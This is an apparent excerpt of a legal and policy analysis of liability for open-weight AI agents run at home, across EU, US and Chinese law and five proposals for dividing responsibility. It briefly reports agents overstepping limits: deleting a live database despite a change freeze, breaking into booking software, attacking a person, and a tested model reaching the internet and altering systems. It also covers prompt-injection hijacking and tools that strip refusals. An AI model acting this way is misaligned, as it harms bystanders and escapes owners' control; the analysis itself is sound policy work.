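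Changing a model rarely makes someone its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Quantizing a model or removing its refusals takes far less, which implies that neither Unsloth nor someone who posts an "uncensored" Qwen becomes the provider of a new model. Someone who does exceed the threshold has to document only the change. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

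Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, ordering corrections and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Releasers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If one organisation's agent runs another's model, national authorities would normally oversee the agent instead, judging by the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

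### Two rules that reach open-source agents

Since 2 December 2026, the law has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to open-source systems too. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended to create such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

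The AI Act's clearest preventive duty for open releases is to put safeguards in place. The European Parliament and Council list several, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its outputs. What counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the provider released the system, since a provider can't change every downloaded copy.

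The ban also limits a provider's responsibility to results that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". It is unclear whether retraining an open model to remove its refusals counts as significant modification. Providers could argue that it does because retraining changes the model itself, while prosecutors could answer that it takes little effort. The ban on using such systems applies to deployers, so it probably doesn't cover a person acting in private, although criminal law can still apply to them.

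The second rule has, since August, required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that an agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. If its provider can't predict whether it will contact anyone, the agent should disclose this by default wherever contact is reasonably likely.

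An OpenClaw agent that emails a shop about a missing bottle fits that description. The same design would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who never learned who ran the agent behind the February attack. But the disclosure duty falls on a provider, and OpenClaw's developers may not count as one if they don't supply it commercially. The owner of a local agent could also remove the disclosure.

The personal-use exclusion has limits here too. Conventus Law's discussion of the May draft guidelines gives the example of a person who shares a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise the mayor's policies. The exclusion doesn't apply, because sharing the deepfake affects public debate.

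### Personal data inside and outside the household

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". So the supplement buyer doesn't need a legal basis to let an agent read old emails and an address book full of other people's details, and doesn't have to answer those people's requests to delete their details. If a hijacked agent leaks the address book, the buyer probably had no duty under the GDPR to secure it.

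The exemption for purely personal activity ends when the activity reaches the public. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice ruled that a Swedish church volunteer who published details about parish colleagues on a public web page could not rely on an earlier version of the exemption. In *Ryneš* (2014), it ruled that a home security camera filming a public street was not purely personal either. By the same reasoning, someone in Europe whose agent publishes accusations about a stranger is responsible for that use of the stranger's data, even if the agent chose the words. The stranger's rights apply even if no one intended the publication.

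The household exemption doesn't cover companies. A search service that receives the agent's queries must follow the GDPR if it can link them to a person. The developer of a framework that runs entirely on the user's machine and sends nothing back doesn't have the same duty, because it handles none of the data. The GDPR's recitals only encourage makers of such software to design it with privacy in mind. A home user who chooses local software for privacy can have fewer legal protections for the data, since no company holds it.

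### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes closest to regulating OpenClaw's default settings. It covers software as well as devices and places most duties on manufacturers, who develop a product and market it under their own name. A free product can still be covered if the maker supplies it commercially, for example by charging more for support than it costs to provide or by using the free program to sell other services.

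Ollama gives away its runtime and sells access to larger models through it, so it is probably a manufacturer. Whether Nous Research is one depends on how far it uses Hermes Agent to earn money. Both points are inferences from the definition. Individual volunteers who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties.

The Act also sets lighter duties for open-source stewards. A steward is a legal entity, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use but doesn't sell it. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some problems, but authorities can't fine them for breaching the Act. A foundation supporting OpenClaw could qualify as a steward.

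Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about one and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what those users can do. The stewards' reporting duty is in an article that applies only from December 2027, so on a literal reading they don't have to report yet.

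These rules might not have changed how Ollama handled its unmarked security fix in February, because the reporting duty applies only when someone is already exploiting a flaw. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed.

On the same date, manufacturers must start supplying products that are secure by default and, where suitable, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. OpenClaw's updater was off when it first appeared, and its agents still run commands without approval. If a commercial supplier shipped OpenClaw with those settings, a regulator could find that the settings break the Act, even though the maintainers consider unapproved commands an intended feature.

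The Act also defines a vulnerability more broadly than the frameworks' security policies do, as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that makes an agent send out a user's details could meet that definition even if it bypasses no login or sandbox. If so, attacks that OpenClaw's maintainers dismiss as ordinary behaviour might be reportable when they involve a manufacturer's product.

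It is less clear whether the Act covers model weights. The Act defines software as computer code, and weights are mostly numbers that other code reads. A regulator could treat weights as part of a product when a company bundles them with a program, but a file of weights on Hugging Face may fall outside the Act.

### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted. If a maker updates its program every week, courts will still have to decide which version it placed on the market and when.

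The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product and a defect in it injures someone, the injured person can hold the company liable, but not the volunteers who wrote the software. A consumer who assembles an agent from this software at home has no such company to sue.

The law is less clear about free models from large companies. Alibaba doesn't charge for most Qwen weights, but it has a cloud business that could benefit from their popularity. A court might count the free releases as commercial activity for that reason, or it might judge each release separately from the cloud business.

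What the user can recover also depends on the kind of harm the agent caused. If the supplement buyer falls ill, the directive covers the injury. It also covers private files that a defective agent destroys, such as family photos. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the buyer couldn't use it to recover the price of an unwanted bottle from the wrong shop.

The wrong dose raises another problem, because information alone is not a product. In *KRONE* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction and sued. The Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An agent's wrong answer is similar in that the information causes the harm, but software that selects a false page and repeats it may also be malfunctioning.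 A claim about a hijacked purchase or deleted files avoids this dispute because the software did more than give advice.

The directive makes such cases somewhat easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules. It can also presume a defect or its connection to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or connection is likely. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the injured person's carelessness can. Someone who turned off every approval prompt or ignored the dose on the bottle might receive less compensation.

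Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. The directive has no equivalent of the one-third compute threshold that the Commission uses to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider under the AI Act. A company that sells a model with its refusals removed could therefore owe damages for that model without being its provider under the Act.

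### United States: negligence and product liability

In the United States, liability comes mostly from state law. To win a negligence case, a person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below it and caused a harm that the law recognises. A user who gives an agent access to email could be liable if the agent sends malware to the user's contacts and this was foreseeable. The user's knowledge would matter, so evidence that the user saw and ignored a warning could help the recipients' case.

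A claim against a developer is harder to win. Courts often deny negligence claims for purely financial losses outside a contract, so the supplement buyer would have a better claim for injury from an overdose than for money lost on the wrong order. A framework's developer can also argue that the user chose the model, the tools and the permissions.

In many states, strict product liability allows a claim without proof of carelessness, but only if the item counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although it suggested that software might be treated differently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the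 ideas it expressed. This early ruling by one trial court suggests that a claim would be stronger if it concerned an agent's missing approval step rather than an incorrect statement in its output.

A local agent also raises the question of who made the finished product. Under a common American rule, the supplier of a sound component isn't liable for a product it had no substantial part in designing. A model releaser could argue that its weights are such a component and that the user built the agent. The rule offers less protection if the component itself is defective, for example because it follows instructions hidden in web pages. Search companies have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely protects them from liability for pages that other people wrote.

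Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. This covers home users as well as companies. The operator in the Shambaugh case claimed not to have ordered the attack. In a California court, that person couldn't use the agent's independence as a defence, but could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the blame. AB 316 creates no new duty, and a claimant still has to identify the person behind the agent.

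### Frontier laws and the federal position

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Chae and colleagues note. By the estimate above, a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 617 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Developers above it must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar focus. Neither law addresses ordinary mistakes by a home agent, such as buying the wrong product.

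The federal government has no comparable binding rules for open weights. It has a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but the review apparently leaves out open models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy attributes this partly to lobbying by NVIDIA and a trade group after some officials suggested restricting Chinese models. The review's details are largely secret.

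Under existing consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about security. A company that advertised approval prompts but shipped a program that ran commands without them could face a case. That case would depend on the false claim, so a company that openly disclosed that its program runs commands without approval by default would be harder to challenge.

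### China regulates services more than private use

China's 2023 Interim Measures, its main rules on generative AI, also focus on suppliers. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), they apply to both open and closed models and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and require their providers to deal with illegal content and act against users who break the law.

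Someone who runs Qwen on a home computer for their own use isn't offering a public service, so the Measures probably don't impose a provider's duties on them. It is less clear what the Measures require of a company that only publishes weights.

China has since addressed agents specifically. AI Agent Store (2026), a trade newsletter, refers to "Implementation Opinions" that the country's internet regulator issued on 8 May 2026. The newsletter advises companies in China to prepare for registration and to match their agents' identity and capability claims to state standards. This advice is for businesses and doesn't establish any duty for people at home.

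### What "as is" can and cannot exclude

OpenClaw, Hermes Agent, llama.cpp and Ollama all use the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damage. Apache 2.0, which covers most Qwen models, has similar terms but makes an exception where the law requires otherwise. It also makes users responsible for deciding whether the work suits their purpose.

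These clauses are reasonable between a volunteer and someone who receives free code. Without them, a person who posts a small program could face claims from thousands of strangers who use it in ways the author never imagined. The clauses also let a company sell its own warranty for open-source software.

Clauses that exclude liability are weaker against consumers. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude liability that the directive imposes. Under EU consumer law, a term that excludes a business's liability for causing death or injury may also be unfair. However, the EU's guarantee rights for digital content generally don't cover free open-source software if the user provides no personal data, or only data used to improve the software. A consumer whose free agent simply works badly therefore has little to claim under those rights.

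U.S. courts generally don't let a seller of a new product use a disclaimer to defeat a product-liability claim for personal injury. The claimant still has to show that the software is a product and that the defendant sold or commercially distributed it. Courts are more willing to enforce limits on liability for financial losses, particularly between businesses.

A licence has even less force against people who never accepted it. Shambaugh didn't install OpenClaw, so its disclaimer couldn't remove any claim Shambaugh might have against its developers. The same is true for someone who receives a phishing email from a hijacked home agent. To hold the developers liable, either person would still have to show that the developers breached a duty.

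### Where nobody has to prevent the harm

Suppose the supplement buyer lives in the EU and uses a small open model, a framework maintained by volunteers with no business behind it, and no paid AI service. Together, the rules above suggest that nobody has a duty to make the agent check the dose, scan the page for hidden instructions or ask before it pays. The model's releaser must have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties for manufacturers don't apply to the volunteers, and a foundation that supports them would have only a steward's duties. The buyer's personal use is exempt from the AI Act's duties for deployers and from the GDPR.

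The search company, the shop and the bank have duties for their own services, but none of them is responsible for the agent as a whole. National fault law may make the buyer pay if the agent injures somebody else, but a buyer injured by the agent may have no one to sue.

The law protects consumers more if a company supplies the framework commercially, even if the program and its risks are identical. That company already has to report exploited vulnerabilities and can be liable for defects, and from December 2027 it will also have to meet the secure-default rules.

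In the table, "unsettled" means that the law's wording leaves real doubt. Entries that apply general rules to local agents are legal inferences.

| Party | AI Act | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act | EU product liability | US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser of a small open model | Duty: copyright policy and training summary. Exempt: documentation | Duty: personal data that it handles in training | Unsettled: whether weights are software | Unsettled: whether a free release is commercial | Unsettled: product, component or information. Exempt: frontier laws |
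| Person who modifies a model and shares it free | Exempt: model duties, below one-third of the original compute | Duty: any personal data used, outside household activity | Exempt: if not commercial | Exempt: if not commercial | Unsettled: duty of care. No autonomy defence in California |
| Volunteer framework project | Unsettled: disclosure by agents | Exempt: if it handles no user data | Exempt: individual contributors. Light duties: a steward | Exempt: if not commercial | Unsettled: duty of care |
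| Company supplying a framework or runtime commercially | Duty: disclosure, if it provides an AI system | Duty: user data that it receives | Duty: reporting now, secure defaults from December 2027 | Liable: defects in products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Unsettled: negligence and product liability |
| Remote search company | Exempt: ordinary lists of results. Duty: disclosure, if its AI interacts with people | Duty: queries that it can link to a person | Unsettled: mostly outside as a separate online service | Unsettled: whether the service is part of a product | Largely exempt: pages written by others |
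| Person using an agent privately at home | Exempt: deployer duties | Exempt: until use goes beyond the household | Exempt: not a manufacturer | Exempt: not a manufacturer | Duty: reasonable care towards others |

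## Competing proposals for dividing responsibility

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no court has yet ruled on an autonomous agent's act as such, and that no legal regime divides responsibility along the whole chain from the model provider to the person who approves the agent's actions. Writers on open models have proposed five main ways to fill this gap. Most of them had companies or very powerful models in mind, so their proposals need some adapting to fit a person who uses an agent at home to order vitamins.

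### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the choices they controlled. With open weights, several parties make those choices, so he holds model developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for a file's origin and integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

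For example, anyone can use Drupal to run a fraudulent website, and Buytaert holds the site's owner responsible for the fraud. But Drupal's security team decides when to announce a flaw, so it is responsible for that decision. The rule is attractive because it doesn't hold people responsible for things they couldn't have changed.

Buytaert argues that a government should block the release of an open model only if the model would make mass-casualty or similarly grave harm much easier to cause than existing tools do, and only if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed that threshold, but thought one eventually would.

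When consumers run agents at home, it is hard to tell who the product builder is. The supplement buyer picks the model, connects the browser and can change every permission, so on a literal reading the buyer built the product. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) leads to a similar result because it puts liability for open-source AI first on the deployer who adapts it for a specific purpose. That makes sense for a business, but it would give a manufacturer's duties to a consumer who pasted commands from a guide and lacks the knowledge to carry them out.

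A defender of the rule could reply that it concerns decisions people actually made. OpenClaw's developers decided that a new agent runs commands without asking. A buyer who never opened the settings didn't make that decision, even though they could have reversed it. Developers would then be responsible for defaults, and users for the settings they change.

### Review before release

Özcan and colleagues stress in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button", so the decision to release them is the releaser's last chance to prevent harm. They propose a tiered system in which most models could stay open, but releasers would share the weights of frontier models above an agreed danger threshold only with verified researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use these models in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

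*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same writers, describes what happens when each developer decides alone. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 for more safety tests, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

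MacCarthy wants the American government to review open models as it reviews closed ones. During security testing, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt the newer model from the same tests just because its weights would be public.

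Critics reply that anyone can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, so reviewers would be testing a version that criminals never use. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by further training or by copying their abilities into another model, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is limited because a hosted provider can still close an account. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss suggests that reviewers could better answer the critics by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring how dangerous the model is without them.

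Industry opposition is broader. ComplexDiscovery reports that a letter signed by OpenAI, Google and others warns against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". MacCarthy also opposes a general ban on open models, but would ban those that fail a review. Hugging Face and the big cloud companies are subject to American law, so such a ban could keep a failed model away from most households even if some people found a copy elsewhere.

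For the supplement buyer, the main weakness is scope. The tiers in *Beyond the Binary* concern advanced models, and Future of Life Institute's related liability proposal, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is narrower still. It would make developers pay for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after they release a model's weights, without proof of carelessness, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose this kind of strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful.

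MacCarthy's argument could apply more broadly because it also covers foreseeable risks in a model's ordinary use. In reviewing those risks, reviewers could check whether a small model obeys instructions hidden in web pages.

### Limits where the model meets the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model usually lacks the information to tell good uses from bad. A phishing email may look like any other email, with the malicious part on the page it links to, which the model never receives. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and blocklists, to be outside the model.

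EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents and offers a formula that came out of a chat with GPT-5.6 Sol:

risk ∝ (reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) / (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)

These quantities have no units, so nobody can calculate a risk with the formula. Multiplying them is still useful because it shows the effect of removing one factor. If an agent has no authority to spend money, that factor is zero for purchases, and so is the product, however capable or easily manipulated the model is. The newsletter also quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Its writer compares the model to an earthquake, arguing that because the hazard is known, the people responsible for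 the buildings have to make them safe.

A well-publicised accident illustrates this approach. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The data could be recovered from a saved snapshot, so the ability to undo the action mattered more than the instruction the agent had ignored. For the supplement order, the equivalent would be a delay in which the buyer could cancel.

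Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects that some safeguards belong in the model and that blanket statements about where to put them don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay is mainly about misuse, also accept exceptions. They think their argument is weaker for prompt injection, and they exclude reliance on flawed medical advice because studying the model makes sense there. The supplement buyer's wrong dose is very close to that last case, and no permission setting can stop an agent from repeating a false number to someone who asked for one.

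Supporters can reply that an agent's system also includes its search tools and site lists, which affect the answer. Another advantage of permissions is that developers can build them once and they work with any model the user installs.

### Passing duties down the chain

In April 2024, the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the resulting report by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists 15 measures and names who should lead each one. Model providers would publish guidance, safety tools and a licence that forbids harmful uses. Hosting services would moderate the models they carry, and application developers would add filters suited to their products.

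Srikumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions. Documentation has a reasonable chance of preventing reckless use, because the user wants things to go well and may only lack information. The releaser often already has that information, which a household would struggle to produce.

Licences can pass down liability as well as information. The sample licence in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) lets people who redistribute the software offer a warranty if they protect earlier contributors from any resulting claims. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that agreeing to a tool's terms transfers responsibility for safe use to the end user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

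The chain ends with the person least likely to read the documents, and even large breaches are hard to stop. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that licences are hard to enforce and that strict ones may push users towards models with fewer conditions. The Future of Life Institute would void contracts that make other parties cover a frontier developer's liability.

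Documents can still be useful without binding the buyer, though. If a model's page stated in machine-readable form that the model often follows planted instructions, OpenClaw's installer could respond by leaving the browser off. This would make the buyer safer even if they never read the page.

### Leaving it with the owner

404 Media reports that Eric Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, has defended them by saying, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a program that removes a model's refusals. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Weidmann calls AI models tools comparable to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Weidmann also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

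These arguments about freedom don't settle who pays when something goes wrong. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. The post applies this rule both to Google running an open model on its own hardware and to a private person running DeepSeek at home.

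Liability without fault has some appeal when an agent harms a stranger. Axios reports that a user in Australia wanted a place in a fully booked exercise class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away someone else's place. The user stood to gain from the agent's work, while the person who lost the place had no part in it. One commenter on the forum post adds that this rule doesn't punish people for looking for problems. Under a negligence rule, a company's own safety tests could become evidence against it.

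But the post proposes criminal as well as civil liability, which is hard to defend for home users. A critic in the discussion accepts that a dog's owner should pay for a victim's stitches, but not that the law should treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim themselves. The post's writer agrees that the law should be more lenient with individuals. Owners also often don't know how much authority they have given an agent, so the case for leaving responsibility with them is much stronger when they have made an informed choice.

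Another commenter suggests compulsory insurance, as for cars. Insurers could charge more for agents that spend money without approval, which would give owners a reason to require approval. Insurance would also help people harmed by an agent whose owner has no savings. But insurers would have to be willing to offer cover, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that they are excluding more AI-related losses as those losses grow.

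### Five tests and three versions of the supplement order

Five questions help to compare the proposals:

- Who can foresee the harm?
- Who can prevent it most cheaply?
- Who can observe it?
- Who can repair the fault after release?
- Whom can an injured person find and make pay?

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least cost avoider. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that for frontier AI this is the developer rather than the user. The caveats matter for a home agent because the least cost avoider depends on the kind of harm.

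A user who wants to make a relative ill might ask the agent for a dose that would do it. The user knows exactly what harm to expect and can prevent it simply by not going ahead. The model's releaser can foresee only the general type of request. It can train the model to refuse such requests, but it can't observe this conversation or repair a copy whose refusals the user has removed. The shop receives an ordinary order. Police could trace the user through that order, so the user is also the easiest person to hold to account.

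*Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a developer can avoid liability for harm when a user deliberately gets around robust safeguards, although this defence isn't absolute. The defence would be weaker for a developer who released the model with hardly any safeguards.

**A page hijacks the agent.** In this case, the buyer asks for a sensible dose and a bottle, but a hidden line on the page sends the order to the wrong shop. The framework's developers and the model's releaser can both foresee this, and many already warn about it. The developers can probably prevent it most cheaply, by making the agent pause for approval before any payment. They can also send an update to existing users, while a releaser would have to persuade those users to install a new model. The bank can see the payment, but the developers can't. The attacker deserves most of the blame but may be impossible to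 find, and a volunteer project may have no money to compensate the buyer.

**A false source misleads an innocent user.** This time the agent repeats the wrong dose from a page that contains no hidden line. Everyone can foresee that some web pages are wrong, but probably only the page's publisher could have known that this one was. The buyer can prevent the harm in seconds by reading the label on the bottle, though a confident answer gives them little reason to look. The search company can remove the page from its results for all its customers at once. It can see which pages it returns but not what the agent tells the buyer. An injured buyer might sue the publisher, if they can identify it.

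The table applies each proposal to the three versions. Most entries are inferences, because the writers didn't discuss these cases.

| Proposal | User asks for something harmful | Page hijacks the agent | False source misleads the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | User | Framework developer for defaults; user for settings they changed | Split between the releaser, the search company and the user |
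| Review before release | Releaser for testing what the model can do; user for the act | Releaser, if the review covers injection | Releaser, if the review covers how the model judges sources |
| Limits where the model meets the system | User, with defences outside the model | Framework developer | Largely unassigned, except for search tools and site lists |
| Documents and licences | User, for breaking the licence | Whoever received the warning and could have acted on it | User, if the terms said to check the answer |
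| Owner of the machine | User | User | User |

The proposals nearly agree about the harmful request. They differ most over whether the releaser, the framework's developers or the owner should be responsible for the hijacked agent. The framework's developers come out ahead on every test except observing the harm and paying for it. All five proposals share a gap in the case of the false dose, because the search company can fix that problem fastest, but none of the main texts behind the proposals gives search companies a specific duty.

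### When nobody has enough control

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes responsibility in agent systems as "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". The parties it considers possibly at fault include the owner, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to commands, and the model provider whose training left the agent open to manipulation.

Responsibility is hard to assign when several parties could each prevent only some of the harm. Suppose five parties could each stop 30% of the hijackings that get past the others. If only one acts, 70% of attacks still succeed. If all five act, the share falls to 0.7^5, or about 17%. Each party could truthfully say that its own safeguard probably wouldn't have saved a particular buyer, even though together they could have stopped most of the attacks. A rule that assigns responsibility to the one party with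 enough control would therefore assign it to no one.

One proposal is joint liability, under which the injured person can claim the full amount from any of the parties, who then divide the bill among themselves. The Future of Life Institute proposes this for frontier developers in the same chain, and *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes it for developers and deployers of systems in continuous use. In a home set-up, though, the party with the most money might have to pay, rather than the most careless one.

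Without such a rule, blame can fall on the person closest to the accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human reviewer who takes the blame when no record shows what that person could see. A buyer who approves a payment is in the same position if the prompt left out the shop's name. Frameworks could help by saving the exact text of each prompt with the user's answer.

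Sometimes nobody can identify the person behind the agent. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the policies of six open-source projects and found that only two, LLVM and matplotlib, addressed agents that act on their own. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible, which doesn't help if there is no human contributor. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh also exposed this gap at SymPy, a mathematics library. Someone proposed a change to SymPy's policy in February 2026. The project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the issue was still open in May.

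### Volunteers, foreign releasers and removable safeguards

Volunteer maintainers may be well placed to prevent a harm but unable to pay for it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has funded open-source AI developers, says these developers often lack the resources to maintain their work, 404 Media reports. Making maintainers pay damages could end a project without compensating anyone. Choosing a safer default costs fairly little, but testing every new model against attacks is expensive. Companies that profit from a free framework, such as a chip maker that publishes a guide to running it, could reasonably pay for the expensive work.

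Foreign releasers raise the opposite problem, since they may have plenty of money but be out of a court's reach. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and argues that an American ban on open models would leave the field to China. Hedlin instead proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. MacCarthy prefers to make safety compliance a condition of selling in the American market, which would also give Washington something to bargain with in talks with China.

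Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Rules for hosts would affect home users because most of them download models from a hub. But a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection, since the newest Chinese models did better than several American ones in Reflection's tests. The payments Hedlin proposes would help the supplement buyer more if the standards covered small models and resistance to hijacking, neither of which the proposal mentions.

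Removable safeguards cause the most trouble when the owner is the threat. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public. The program Heretic can remove a model's refusals in a few minutes with two lines of instructions. Weidmann is also working to keep Heretic available if hubs start deleting these modified models.

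Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so it is unreasonable to expect the releaser to guarantee that its refusals will last. Removal can also make responsibility clearer, because someone who removes a safeguard has made a decision and may leave a record of it. Downloading a model that somebody else has modified is weaker evidence of responsibility, since the user might only want fewer pointless refusals. Removal is much less of a problem for safeguards against hijacking, because owners want their agents protected.

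### Where the comparison with cars fails

Buytaert offers vehicle safety as a model for dividing responsibility. Governments set standards, manufacturers certify that their cars meet them, and drivers must pass a test. American states also license bars, and many let people sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who then injured them. Each rule applies to someone who controls a particular decision, and none relies on drivers alone.

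Cars also do well on the five tests. Manufacturers can foresee many dangers through crash tests, and police and insurers learn about serious accidents. A recall can repair a fault after sale. A number plate identifies the car, and compulsory insurance usually means somebody can pay.

None of these arrangements exist for a local web agent. No single company assembles it, nobody can recall the weights, and it has no equivalent of a number plate. An accident may leave no record outside the house. The agent is closer to a kit car that the owner builds from parts, but British authorities inspect kit cars before they go on public roads, while an agent can use the web minutes after installation. Applying the whole system to agents would mean registering and inspecting home computers, which would destroy much of the privacy that people want from local models.

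Security disclosure in open-source software is a closer match in some ways, because it already works without a manufacturer or a register of users. Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes a notice and tells site owners to upgrade. Developers of agent frameworks can do the same for bugs in their code. But this method depends on having a fix. If a small model tends to follow instructions embedded in web pages, its releaser may be unable to patch that, and a better model may not fit on the owner's computer. The framework's developers could still limit what the agent can do with that model, but only if someone told them about the weakness and they treated it as their problem.
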